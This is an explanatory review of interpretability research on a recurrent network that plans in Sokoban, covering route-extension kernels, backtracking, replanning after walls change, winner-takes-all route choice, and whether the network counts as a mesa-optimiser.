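where *R* and *D* are the "right" and "down" activations on the neighbouring squares, *a* is the strength of the linear kernels, *b* now stands for the strength of the turn kernels, and *s* is a stopping signal. The "up" channel contributes in the same way as the "down" channel. Because *a* is larger than *b*, a route normally runs straight until something stops it, and only then does the weaker turn signal take over. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the same order: straight extension first, then turns near walls or near squares already marked with a perpendicular direction.

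Without negative signals to stop them, the linear kernels would extend a route past its target and, in the other direction, back behind its box. In one "right" channel, the kernels spread activation onto the squares of the box and the target, but negative signals from the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled it. Negative signals also keep routes out of walls and help the network prune failed routes.

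The agent's own path depends partly on the box routes. One kernel copies marks from a "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel and shifts them up by one square, because an agent that pushes a box down has to stand above it. The agent channels also have their own forward and backward extension kernels. This fits Bush and colleagues' impression that the network mainly plans the box routes and then adds the agent's walking.

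The rules for extending and turning describe the average pattern over many kernels, and a single kernel may do something else. When Taufeeque and colleagues displayed the separate kernels that connect "box down" channels to one another, many showed the expected pattern but most did not. The channels also sit a square or two out of line with the board, so the researchers had to correct for the shifts to compare the two. Some channels mark a planned move with a negative number instead of a positive one.

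### Two fronts on a strip

A corridor of seven squares shows how the network benefits from working from both ends. The box is on square 1, the target is on square 7, and the agent stands behind the box. In this simplified example, the encoder marks only the box and target squares, and each extension lengthens a run by one square.

| Extensions | Run from the box | Run from the target | Run from the box alone |
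|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1–2 | 6–7 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 5–7 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 4–7 (the runs meet) | 1–4 |
| 6 | | | 1–7 (reaches the target) |

The two runs meet on square 4 after three extensions, whereas a single run needs six to reach the target.

In the real network, the encoder marks several squares at once, which gives the route a head start. The network can also extend a route by more than one square per step. A convolution inside a layer moves activation by at most one square, but several layers have channels for the same direction, and each can add a square. On a 20-by-20 level, the marks spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. The board passed through 36 layers in those steps, so the marks spread much more slowly than the limit of one square per layer.

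### Comparison with textbook bidirectional search

*Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (Shperberg, Morad and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure that most bidirectional algorithms follow. The algorithm keeps two lists of positions that it has reached but not yet expanded, one for each direction. In each round it chooses a direction, expands one position from that list and checks whether the search from the other end has also reached any of the new positions. If so, it has found a complete route, and it keeps the lowest-cost route found so far. It also maintains a lower bound on the cost of any solution, and it stops when the best route found costs no more than this bound.

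In the corridor example, the textbook algorithm alternates between the two ends, expanding squares 1, 7, 2, 6, 3 and 5 in turn. The last expansion produces square 4, which the forward search has already reached. A search from the box alone also takes six expansions, of squares 1 to 6. Working from both ends saves the textbook algorithm expansions only where routes branch. The DRC saves time even in the corridor because it extends both runs during the same convolution.

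| | Textbook bidirectional search | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| What it extends | Complete states, which in Sokoban give the positions of the agent and all the boxes | A separate route for each box |
| Where it starts | The start state and the goal state | Every box and every target, and the agent |
| How it extends | One state at a time | All runs at once, across the whole board |
| How it keeps track | Lists of the states it has reached, with their costs | Marks on the squares, with no list |
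| How the two sides meet | It checks each new state against the other side | Both runs are in the same channels, so they join up |
| When it stops | When no cheaper route is possible | When negative signals cancel further growth |

The most important difference between the two methods is what they treat as a state. Four identical boxes and an agent can be arranged on 64 open squares in about 38 million ways, and a textbook search treats each arrangement as a separate state. A single box has only 64 possible positions, so planning for each box separately keeps the problem small enough for a few dozen channels. However, a route that works for one box may get in the way of another, and the extension kernels alone do not prevent this.

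The DRC also has no equivalent of the textbook stopping rule. A bidirectional algorithm cannot always accept the first route it finds, because a shorter one may turn up later. Taufeeque and colleagues found neither a lower bound on route length nor a running record of the shortest route in the DRC. When two routes are possible, the channels for different directions compete, and the shorter route does not always win.

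The agent can search backwards in Sokoban even though it cannot pull boxes, because the search only requires the square each box would have come from, which the backward kernels supply. According to Bush and colleagues, Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start from. In many other tasks it is hard to say which end states to work back from, and most planning agents in reinforcement learning search only forwards. Bush and colleagues therefore don't recommend bidirectional search for such agents in general, but take the result as a reason to let agents learn a planning method that fits their environment.

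Parallel growth also weakens one of the 2024 study's arguments against search. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between how much extra computation helps the DRC on a level and how many positions A\* expands there. They took this as a sign that the DRC works differently from A\*, and it was one reason they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. But A\* expands positions one at a time, while the DRC extends all its routes together. The computation the DRC needs should therefore depend more on how far its routes have to grow than on how many positions a serial algorithm would examine. The lack of correlation rules out a close copy of A\*, but it is little evidence of whether the DRC searches in some other way.

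### Boards unlike the training levels

If routes grow from boxes and targets, they should appear on any board that has both. Bush and colleagues tested this by removing the agent from some levels. The network had never trained on such levels, and no move could have any effect there. In all five examples they show, the network still formed routes connecting boxes to targets. But in some of these levels the arrows later disappeared completely, and the researchers could not explain why.

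They also tried levels with more than the usual four boxes and targets. In the three examples they show with five of each and the two with six, the network again drew routes between boxes and targets. Guez and colleagues had already shown that a DRC could solve levels with extra boxes. Judging by the arrows, it starts a route from each extra box in the same way as from the other four, because it uses the same kernels on every square.

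These examples are also selected, so they don't give a success rate. They don't show that the network compares alternative routes either, because kernels that extend marks from boxes and targets would produce arrows on these boards without any comparison.

### Part of a transition model

A textbook Sokoban planner's transition model gives the whole board after a push. The extension kernels encode only how a move changes the position of one box. A push to the right moves the box one square to the right, so the next part of its route has to start there. Another kernel encodes that the agent must be above a box to push it down.

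In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues said that the kernels form a transition model, but in the abstract of the conference version they said that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model". The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The kernels specify which square comes next, and the stopping signals rule out moves through walls, but the kernels do not compute the whole board after a push. They make legal routes more likely without guaranteeing them. Bush and colleagues found early drafts that the agent could not have carried out because it had no way to get behind the box.

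The kernels are also evidence that the DRC does not assemble its routes from memorised pieces of training levels. A network that had learned the usual arrows for each kind of corridor would need weights that recognise those corridors, but the extension kernels repeatedly apply a one-step rule that follows from how boxes move in Sokoban. A long route around several corners therefore needs no stored pattern of its own. The preference for straight lines, however, does not come from the rules of the game, since a box can change direction on any square where the agent can get behind it. This preference is closer to a learned heuristic, and it influences which routes the network draws first.

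### Four more networks

Because one network could have learned this method by chance, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same kernels in their four additional DRCs and averaged those that connect box channels for the same direction. In all four networks, the averaged kernels had large weights along the direction of the route, both forwards and backwards, and weights near zero elsewhere. The networks also divided their channels similarly, with 21 to 28 for box movements and 6 to 8 for the agent's path.

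The decoded routes of the separately trained network that Bush and colleagues studied also grew from both ends, which adds some independent support. But all these networks are DRCs that play Sokoban, and their board-shaped memory and local convolutions make extending a route square by square easy to learn. The replication shows that training reliably leads this architecture to the same method. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer or another kind of network might learn a different method, and so might a DRC that plays a different game.

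### What the kernels leave unexplained

The kernels explain the route of each box, but not the order in which the agent follows the routes. Sometimes the agent pushes one box part of the way, goes off to push another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how the network determines when to switch, or why a small change, such as moving the agent by one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, sometimes results in a different plan.

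It is also unclear how the two ends of a route meet. In a corridor they cannot miss each other, but on an open board a run from a box and a run from a target could pass along different rows. Early researchers on bidirectional search thought that such misses made their guided searches perform poorly, until *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered* (Kaindl and Kainz, 1997) showed that the cause was different. In the DRC, routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and the target are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. This tendency partly serves the same purpose as the heuristic function in A\*, but Taufeeque and colleagues have not found what produces it.

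## What the network does when a route is blocked or a new one opens

The kernels extend every route in a straight line until something stops it, so some routes run into dead ends. The network then has to backtrack by removing the last part of the route and trying another branch. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC does this with the same kernels that extend routes, whereas a programmer would normally write separate instructions for backtracking.

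The same kernels can lengthen a route or cancel it because a kernel multiplies whatever it receives by fixed weights. A kernel that copies a positive mark one square to the right, lengthening the route, does the same with a negative mark, which cancels the mark already on that square. When the backward kernels have grown a route from a target into a wall, the forward kernels can carry a negative signal from the wall back towards the target.

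### One wrong branch, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process on a 20-by-20 board they call the "backtrack level". One run of marks grows forwards from the box. Another grows backwards from the target and takes the wrong branch. Its marks point towards the target, so it consists of "down" pushes where it grows upwards and "right" pushes where it grows left.

At junction D1, this run can continue upwards or turn left. The linear kernels supply a strong "down" mark there, and the turn kernels a weaker "right" mark. The stronger mark suppresses the weaker one, so the run continues upwards. At D2 it reaches a wall and turns left. At D3 it reaches a second wall and can go no further.

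On wall squares such as D3, the output gate *o* of the "right" channel is strongly negative. The gate multiplies the rest of the update, so the mark the kernels would have placed on the wall comes out negative. The forward kernels then copy this negative mark from D3 towards D2. As the failed branch weakens, so does the "down" mark at D1, which then stops suppressing the "right" mark. The run grows left from D1 and joins the run from the box.

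Some invented numbers show how the other branch can take over. Suppose the "down" mark at D1 has a strength of 1, and the "right" mark would have a strength of 0.4 if nothing suppressed it. The wall produces a signal of −1, which keeps 90% of its strength with each square it travels. After three squares the signal is −0.73, which reduces the "down" mark to 0.27, so the "right" mark takes over. If the signal kept only 70% per square, it would arrive as −0.34. The "down" mark would then stay at 0.66, and the network would keep the route into the dead end.

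The real network also depends on the balance between these strengths. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied some of its weights by 1.4 to help it plan on a 40-by-40 version of the level. The plan got stuck in a loop, and the network could no longer backtrack out of it.

The closest textbook method is depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then returns to the last junction with an untried branch. Depth-first search has to keep track of these junctions. Nobody has found such a record in the DRC, and the mechanism does not need one, because the turn kernels keep weakly marking the other branch, and that mark takes effect once the stronger one fades. Presumably the wall's negative signal also has to persist, or the failed branch would grow again.

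A rule of thumb that uses only the squares around D1 would keep choosing the upward branch, because that branch is clear near D1. The network changes its choice at D1 because of a wall further along, before the two runs have joined. This comes close to search under the 2024 definition, since the network rejects the first route because of where it leads and then generates a second. But it drops a branch that fails and keeps one that works, as a simple depth-first search does, rather than comparing the values of finished routes.

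### Making the wall signal positive

The negative mark at D3 might accompany the backtracking without causing it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, which made the negative ones positive. With this change, the network extended the failed branch straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

They then repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which the activation of a planned move fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had been negative. In each case they made the neighbouring square positive and counted a success if the planned move kept its activation. The intervention succeeded in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term path channels (margin of error 5.0 percentage points) and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones (3.3 points).

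Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to what the channels do. When a distant move disappears from the long-term channels, a failed route is the likely cause. In the short-term channels, a planned move may disappear for reasons other than a blocked route. Negative activations there also help one direction win over the others at a square, and they are part of heuristics that prevent deadlocks, positions from which the agent can no longer solve the level. The researchers expect the short-term channels to score higher if they filter out such cases, but they have not reported doing so.

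These percentages don't show how often the network backtracks or how often it finds a workable route afterwards, because the researchers selected cases in which a negative neighbour came before the drop. The edit also adds a positive signal as well as removing the negative one. The kernels can pass that positive signal on to the planned move, which might have preserved some moves that were fading for another reason. Setting the neighbouring square to zero would have been a cleaner test. Even so, the plan that ran through a wall is good evidence that the network depends on the negative signal to keep its routes legal.

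Backtracking may also explain some of the mismatch between the path channels and the agent's later moves. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the channels sometimes represent alternatives that the network later rejects, and these would count as errors when the channels are compared with the agent's actual moves.

### Open routes that the agent cannot use

A Sokoban route can fail even if no wall stands on it, because the agent has to get behind the box for every push. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which their network first drew an unworkable route for a box and then replaced it with another:

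| Problem with the first route | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot push the box up onto the target at the end of a corridor | A longer route to the same target |
| The agent cannot get below a box at the entrance of a corridor to push it up | A longer route that avoids the corridor |
| The box would seal a corridor that the agent needs to reach another box and target | A longer route that avoids the corridor |
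| The agent cannot get above a box at the entrance of a corridor to push it down | A route through a corridor further away |
| The agent cannot push the box left where the route requires it | A longer route to the same target |

The project page *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* explains one such failure. The shortest route takes a box to the right along a corridor and then up onto a target. For the last push, the agent would have to stand below the box, but the box blocks the corridor that leads there.

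In the last level in the table, the probe decoded the unworkable route after the first tick and a different route after the second. The network dropped the first route before the agent moved. In three of the other levels, the researchers show the plan only once per move, so the network may have corrected it while the agent was walking.

Bush and colleagues take these corrections as evidence that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. The wall signal that Taufeeque and colleagues traced cannot fully explain the corrections, because the squares on the rejected routes are open. The network must also respond to whether the agent can get behind the box, but neither group has traced how.

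A learned heuristic might be enough in some of these levels. A box at the mouth of a narrow corridor with a bend further along is a small, recognisable pattern, and the network could have learned during training that pushing the box in usually fails. The third level in the table is harder to explain this way, because the route would work if not for another box elsewhere. But when the corridor is long, the network fails most levels with the sealed-corridor trap unless it gets extra computation. It can work out that a push will seal a corridor, but not always before it has to move.

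Bush and colleagues also give five examples in which the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one. In one level, during the first three ticks, the network planned to push both the lower left and upper left boxes to the leftmost target, which was the only one the upper left box could reach. Over the next two ticks, it redirected the lower left box to a target at the top and kept the upper left box's route unchanged. In another level, it again redirected the box that had an alternative.

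Bush and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that a box on a target fills it. These two examples also suggest that the network takes into account which targets each box can reach, since a rule that gave the target to the nearer box would sometimes leave the other box with no target it could reach. But a guess would be right half the time, so two selected examples are weak evidence.

### A wall appears across the planned route

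In all these levels the board stayed the same, and the network was correcting its own first attempt. Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. In five levels they designed by hand, they placed a wall on an obvious route between a box and its target after the agent's first step. The network had trained only on levels with fixed walls.

In all five examples, the network formed a new route over the next few steps. In one level, it had planned to push a box straight down to a target. After the wall appeared, it planned to push the box left, down and then right. In another, it replaced a straight push down with a route right, down, left and then up onto the target.

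These results rule out a fixed habit, because an agent that replayed a stored route would have kept the old plan. They are also evidence against the sidestepping rule from the small grid, which responds to a wall only when the agent stands next to it. The decoded plan shows the box's whole detour in advance, including pushes away from the target. In the last example, the box has to go past the target and come back up, which a rule that always reduced the box's distance to the target would not allow.

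Bush and colleagues describe the network as recognising that the wall invalidates its plan, but the backtracking mechanism suggests a simpler account. The DRC receives the whole board at every step and rewrites its route at every tick. A new wall on the route would produce the same kind of negative signal as one present from the start, and the kernels would carry that signal back to the last junction. The network would not need to detect that the board had changed. However, this account combines results from two separately trained networks, and nobody has tested it by editing the signal from a newly added wall.

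According to the project page, memorised heuristics may no longer apply on boards unlike the training levels, whereas a learned search procedure should still work. This is a good argument against rules tied to particular layouts, but a weaker one against local rules that apply on any board, such as the extension kernels. The network's response looks like search because many local updates combine, so that a wall in one place changes the route in another.

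A network could also pass this test without revising an earlier plan. If it computed a complete route from the current board before every move and then discarded it, it would avoid the new wall just as well.

### A wall disappears and a shorter route opens

The opposite experiment helps to tell these two possibilities apart. Bush and colleagues removed a wall during play, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. The old route still worked, so the network could ignore the change and still solve the level. It changed its plan in three of the five examples and kept the old route in the other two:

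| Wall removed after | Old route for the box | New route | Network's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Up, right, down | Right | Switched |
| Step 3 | Right, up, left, down | Left, up | Kept the old route |
| Step 2 | Left, up, right | Right, up | Switched |
| Step 2 | Up and around the wall | A shorter route through the gap | Kept the old route |
| Step 1 | Around the wall | Down | Switched |

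A network that planned from scratch before every move should ignore its old plan and respond only to the current board. The two cases in which the network kept the longer route therefore suggest that its stored plan influences the next one. But Bush and colleagues do not report what the network plans when the gap is there from the start, so it might have preferred the longer route on those two boards anyway.

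Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network represents some routes as complete and does not search further for those boxes. If so, whether it switches to a new route should depend on how close the old one was to complete when the wall disappeared. The examples fit this loosely. The network switched in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Five hand-picked levels are far too few to show a trend, and the number of steps is only a rough guide to whether a route is complete.

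The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe could produce the same result without a signal that marks a route as complete. A new wall places a negative signal directly on the existing route. Removing a wall only removes a negative signal elsewhere, so a new run of marks still has to grow through the gap and compete with the established route, which suppresses other directions on the squares where the two meet. Under this explanation, the network may start to extend the shorter route but fail to establish it, whereas a "completed route" signal should prevent it from extending that route at all. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking the decoded plans for faint marks in the gap.

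The network worked out the old route for this particular level a few steps earlier, and the route leads to the target, so keeping it is not a habit in the usual sense, though it can look like one. A planner that searches well but replans only when something blocks its way would also miss a new shortcut. The hand-written planner in Madani and colleagues' experiments, for example, replanned when an unexpected barrier stopped it. A missed shortcut is therefore better evidence about when the network reconsiders a route than about how it found the route.

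The network had little to gain from looking for openings during training, because the walls never moved. Once it had a good route for a box, finding a shorter one could only have avoided the small penalty for each extra step. If a planned route in Sokoban goes through a wall, the box stays where it is, whereas a longer route usually adds only a few moves.

### What a larger experiment would measure

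Bush and colleagues chose these examples for display too, so "five out of five" and "three out of five" are not success rates. The examples show how the decoded plan changes, but not whether the agent always went on to solve the level.

A larger version could use hundreds of ordinary Sokoban levels. After a few steps, the experimenters would decode the route for one box and place a wall on it, provided a search algorithm could still solve the level. They would then measure how often the network finds another legal route, how many ticks it needs, how often the agent solves the level, and how many more moves it takes than the shortest solution to the changed board.

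Two controls would make these numbers easier to interpret. The first would place the new wall away from the route. A network that responds to the blockage should keep its plan, while one disrupted by the unusual event itself might change it. The second would erase the network's memory before showing it the same changed board. If the network then did better, its old plan would be interfering with its performance.

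Erasing the memory would also test the conjecture about completed routes. The experimenters could remove walls at different times and record whether the decoded route already ran from the box to the target without a gap. If the conjecture is right, the network should usually miss the shortcut if the route was already complete and usually take it if the route still had a gap. Erasing the stored route just as the wall is removed should make the network take the shortcut in both cases.

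Researchers could also use the intervention from the backtrack level in the added-wall experiment. If the same mechanism is at work, making the new wall's signal positive should leave the old route in place, even though it now runs through the wall. If the network still replaced the route, it would have to be detecting the blockage some other way.

### Later tests of replanning

No later study appears to have run such an experiment on a Sokoban DRC, but Du and Chung (2026) returned to the network that Bush and colleagues analysed. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they gave the trained network to a group of AI research agents and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no access to the web or the original results. Du and Chung divided those results into 11 findings, four of them about how the network builds and revises its plans. Over three runs,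 the agents recovered an average of 75.8 percent of the findings.

This is only limited support for the results on replanning. The agents did better on the findings about probes than on those about building and revising plans, and they missed that routes grow in both directions. Chung also worked on the original study, and the 2025 paper may have been in the training data of the agents' language models. Du and Chung tested the AI agents, not the Sokoban network, so the exercise does not show how often the network succeeds when a route is blocked.

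*HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a different kind of network in mazes that change during play. The network is recurrent, has about 540,000 weights, sees the whole maze and moves one square at a time. One environment has four rooms joined by four doors, one of which is always closed. At every step, there is a 5 percent chance that one of the four is picked at random to be the closed door. The other environment is a new maze in every episode, with ten extra walls and five doors, each of which has a 5 percent chance of opening or closing at every step.

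After training, the network reached the goal in about 99 percent of episodes in both environments. Its journeys averaged close to 10 steps, which is about the best possible given the doors, so it cannot have spent much time waiting at doors when there was a quicker way round. Journey length is better evidence of replanning than the success rate, because a closed door reopens after about 20 steps on average and an episode lasts up to 80, so an agent that simply waited would usually reach the goal too.

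Dang and Rawlinson also compared a version of the network that carries its internal state from one move to the next with a version that starts every move from the same random state. Both learned the task, although in the random mazes the version that carries its state over learned faster in four of five training runs. Because the version that restarts also learned the task, a network can cope with moving doors by working out each move afresh, so good performance in a changing maze does not by itself show that a network stores a plan and revises it.

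To look for a stored plan, Dang and Rawlinson measured how much the network's internal state changed while it computed a single move. When the state was carried over, it started closer to its final value, and it changed more if a door had just opened or closed. This would be expected if the state contained a route that the network kept when possible and revised when necessary. But Dang and Rawlinson did not decode any routes from the state, which might have changed only because the picture of the maze had changed. They also grouped all door changes together, including those irrelevant to the agent's route, so their results cannot show whether this network, like the DRC, responds more reliably to a blockage than to a new opening.

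Unlike the Sokoban network, this one was trained with moving doors throughout. It could have learned a specific skill for responding to them, so its high success rate is weak evidence of how the DRC would do in a larger test.

A study of planning in the brain found a closer parallel to the wall signal. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to collect reward in small mazes whose walls changed on every trial, using examples of the best moves instead of rewards. The researchers found a separate pattern of activity for each possible future move, such as going from one particular square to the next in three moves' time. The input for a wall inhibited the patterns for moves through that wall much more than those for other moves.

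In both kinds of network, a wall suppresses plans that would go through it. This makes it more plausible that the DRC's negative wall signal is a common solution rather than one specific to Sokoban. In Jensen and colleagues' networks, however, the walls changed only between trials, so each network could plan with the correct walls from the start. The study does not show what happens to a finished plan when a wall appears.

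Jensen and colleagues tested how stable a network's finished plan is. They used a maze with two good routes, one slightly better than the other, and waited until the network had settled on the better one. They then stimulated the activity that represented a single place on the other route. Weak stimulation had no lasting effect, but strong stimulation switched the whole plan to the other route, including the parts they had not stimulated.

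When the stimulation stopped, the trained networks returned to the better route, but a network that Jensen and colleagues had wired by hand to plan in the same way stayed with the worse one. In another test, the hand-wired network chose the shorter of two routes unless its activity started close to the longer one. A planning network can therefore keep a longer route after a shorter one becomes available because its activity is already close to the longer route, without any signal that the route is complete.

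## How one route is chosen, and why it is not always the shortest

A box often has more than one good route to its target. When the target lies below the box and to its right, the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two such routes of equal length and watched the path channels. Both routes appeared during the first step, with marks of similar strength on the box's square. Over the next two steps, the "down" mark became dominant, the "right" mark faded, and the network chose to push the box down first.

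### How one direction silences the others

The choice comes from the kernels that connect the short-term box channels to one another. On average, these kernels reinforce a direction's own mark on a square and subtract the marks for the other three directions. For direction *d*, the signal on one square is roughly

*s*·*x*<sub>d</sub> − *c*·(sum of the marks for the other directions),

where *x*<sub>d</sub> is the current strength of the mark for *d*, and *s* and *c* are positive numbers set by training. A function that flattens out at both ends then keeps the result within limits. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism *winner-takes-all*, because repeating the update turns a small lead into a complete one.

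This can happen quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that *s* is 1.5, *c* is 0.5, and strengths stay between 0 and 1. If the "down" mark starts at 0.52 and the "right" mark at 0.48, the gap between them doubles every round. If an experimenter sets *c* to 0, both marks grow to the maximum.

| Round | "Down" | "Right" | "Down" with *c* = 0 | "Right" with *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
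| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues did the equivalent of the last two columns in the real network. They set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero and reran the level with two equal routes, and both routes stayed active. They tested only one purpose-built level, but the edit was narrow and had the predicted effect, so it is good evidence that the network chooses between routes through these kernels.

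The long-term channels do not take part in the competition, so they can keep a different move for later on the same square.

When two routes are equally good, the choice between them has to be arbitrary. This network chooses "down" over "right" because its "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its "right" channels do. A textbook algorithm also needs a rule for breaking ties, and a fixed preference for one direction does no harm when the routes are the same length.

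The winner-takes-all pattern appeared early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues went through saved copies of the network and compared the average weight from each direction to itself with the average weight from each direction to the others:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|).

The score is +1 when a direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others, and −1 when it does the reverse. For the first 10 million training steps, both weights were close to zero and the score was about −1. It then rose sharply and reached +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the 2 billion steps in the full training run.

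Once the two weights have opposite signs, the score depends only on those signs, so it reaches +1 even if both weights are tiny. The network had the right pattern of reinforcement and inhibition within the first 1 percent of training, but the weights kept growing until training ended, to about 0.5 for reinforcement and 0.2 for inhibition. Most of the other DRCs the researchers trained from different starting points ended up with the same pattern.

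### A race that the longer route can win

Winner-takes-all selects the stronger mark, which need not belong to the shorter route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network favours whichever route it completes first. To test this, they built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 squares on the right. Before the first step, they wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's memory.

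The network completed both routes and then kept the longer one, which had 13 squares. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the linear kernels carried the longer route to the target with a higher activation, and a winner-takes-all mechanism then deleted the shorter one. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, the network kept the short route.

Moving the end of one route back by one square reversed the choice, although the full lengths were 13 and 7 both times. This is strong evidence that the network was not comparing full lengths. It is weaker evidence about ordinary play, because the researchers tested only one level and put the network into a state that it might never reach by itself. They also did not swap the shapes of the two routes, so it is unclear how much the layout around the target contributed to the choice of the longer route.

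In ordinary play, the network usually finds short routes because it starts all routes at the same time. Each convolution extends a route by about one square, so a route of 7 squares normally connects before a route of 13, and a winner-takes-all mechanism then removes the slower one. In the test, the researchers cancelled this advantage by giving the long route a head start of 11 squares and the short one a head start of 5.

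The shorter route's advantage can be small. On a grid, the lengths of two routes between the same squares always differ by an even number, so unequal routes differ by at least two squares. On the 20-by-20 backtrack level, routes grew by roughly two squares per step from each end, so a route that is two squares shorter connects about half a step sooner, which is one or two ticks.

Because the routes differ so little, their shape could matter as well as their length. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so the planner might sometimes choose a slightly longer route with few bends over a shorter one with many. Taufeeque and colleagues have not reported testing this. An established route also has a head start over a shortcut that opens during play.

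Winner-takes-all may also contribute to the unexplained switches of plan that follow a tiny change to a level, such as moving the agent by one square. It magnifies small differences in activation, but would not explain where those differences come from. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the switches do not track which plan is optimal, so they seem more likely to come from learned heuristics than from a procedure that measures routes.

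### What Dijkstra's algorithm and A\* compare

Dijkstra's algorithm expands the square with the smallest *g*, the cost of getting there from the start. If every move costs the same, it explores squares in the same order as breadth-first search, apart from ties. A\* expands the square with the smallest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *h* is the estimated cost from that square to the goal. Both algorithms would take the 7-square route in the test above, because both count the squares a route has already used.

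The table shows the values each method would compare if each square counted as one unit and *h* gave the correct remaining distance. Each pair lists the long route first.

| Squares left to complete | *g* in Dijkstra's algorithm | *f* in A\* | Choice of both algorithms | Choice of the DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 11 and 5 | 13 and 7 | Short | Long |
| 3 and 2 | 10 and 5 | 13 and 7 | Short | Short |

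The DRC's choices match the first column more closely than the other two. The most similar textbook algorithm is greedy best-first search, which expands whatever seems closest to the goal and ignores the distance already covered. But that algorithm estimates the remaining distance, whereas the DRC extends both routes and keeps the one that arrives first or most strongly.

An estimate that never overshoots is enough to guarantee a shortest route if A\* may expand a square again. For the common version that never does, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, give a stricter condition. The estimate must be *consistent*, which means that for every square *n* and each of its neighbours *n*′,

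*h*(*n*) ≤ *c*(*n*, *n*′) + *h*(*n*′),

where *c*(*n*, *n*′) is the cost of moving from one to the other. The estimate must also be zero at the goal. On a grid, the number of rows plus columns to the goal changes by exactly one with each move, so it meets the condition. With an inconsistent estimate, A\* might first reach a square by a roundabout route, mark it as finished, and never correct its cost.

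A\* stops and returns a route only when the goal has the smallest *f* of all the squares still waiting. Every unfinished route then has an *f* at least as large, and since *f* never overstates the length of the best route through a square, none of them can turn out shorter. The DRC has no such stopping rule and suppresses the other routes once one connects.

### Is the strength of a route its value?

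In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the future reward from a given position or plan. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels do a similar job. Backtracking lowers the activation of a route that leads into a wall, and a winner-takes-all mechanism then selects the route with the strongest activation. Other channels can also influence the plan by raising or lowering a route's activation.

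The resemblance does not extend to route length. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step. Pushing a box 13 squares therefore loses at least 1.3 points, and pushing it 7 squares loses at least 0.7, so a value function that matched the training reward would rate the shorter route at least 0.6 points higher, other things being equal. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels do not represent length at all. They describe the mismatch as benign, and it probably does little harm in ordinary levels, where short routes usually connect first and solving the level earns 10 points.

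The same activation marks a planned move and, through its strength, helps determine whether that move stays in the plan. A weak activation might belong to a bad route or to one that has only just started to grow. A\*, by contrast, stores each square's cost separately from the route that leads to it. In the DRC, each layer has its own version of the plan with its own strengths, and the chosen route depends on how these versions settle.

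In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say they found "sort of a value function", which is a fair description. The activations carry information about whether a route works and affect which route the agent takes, but they do not estimate how much reward each route will bring.

The DRC also outputs an estimate of future reward alongside its move. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably calculates this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has information about the length of its plan but does not use it to choose between routes. The estimate helps adjust the weights during training and has no direct role in selecting a move.

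### The claim to have found a mesa-optimiser

The difference between the reward and the path strengths is relevant to whether the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Training is one optimiser, since it adjusts the weights to increase reward. If the trained network also searches for ways to reach a goal, it is a second optimiser, and Taufeeque and colleagues warned in 2024 that its goal may differ from the one it was trained on.

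*Pacing outside the box*, a post about the 2024 study from the research organisation FAR AI, had already called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser. That claim was hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, which concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. After tracing the kernels, Taufeeque and colleagues made the claim more firmly in *Interpreting learned search*. They said they could now identify the network's planning process and its learned value function, and that the network therefore showed that some agents are mesa-optimisers.

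One reader of the post asked whether extra time might let the network extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would, without any planning. Later work largely answers this question by showing that the network uses the extra ticks to extend routes, remove blocked ones and settle conflicts between them, and that intervening on these processes changes the plan as expected.

The same reader pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to search internally through a space of possibilities. This requirement is harder for the DRC to meet. In the level with two equal routes, the network represented two candidates and selected one. In the seeded test, changing how far one candidate had to go changed the selection. But the network makes these choices separately on each square and for each box, and it never scores a complete solution.

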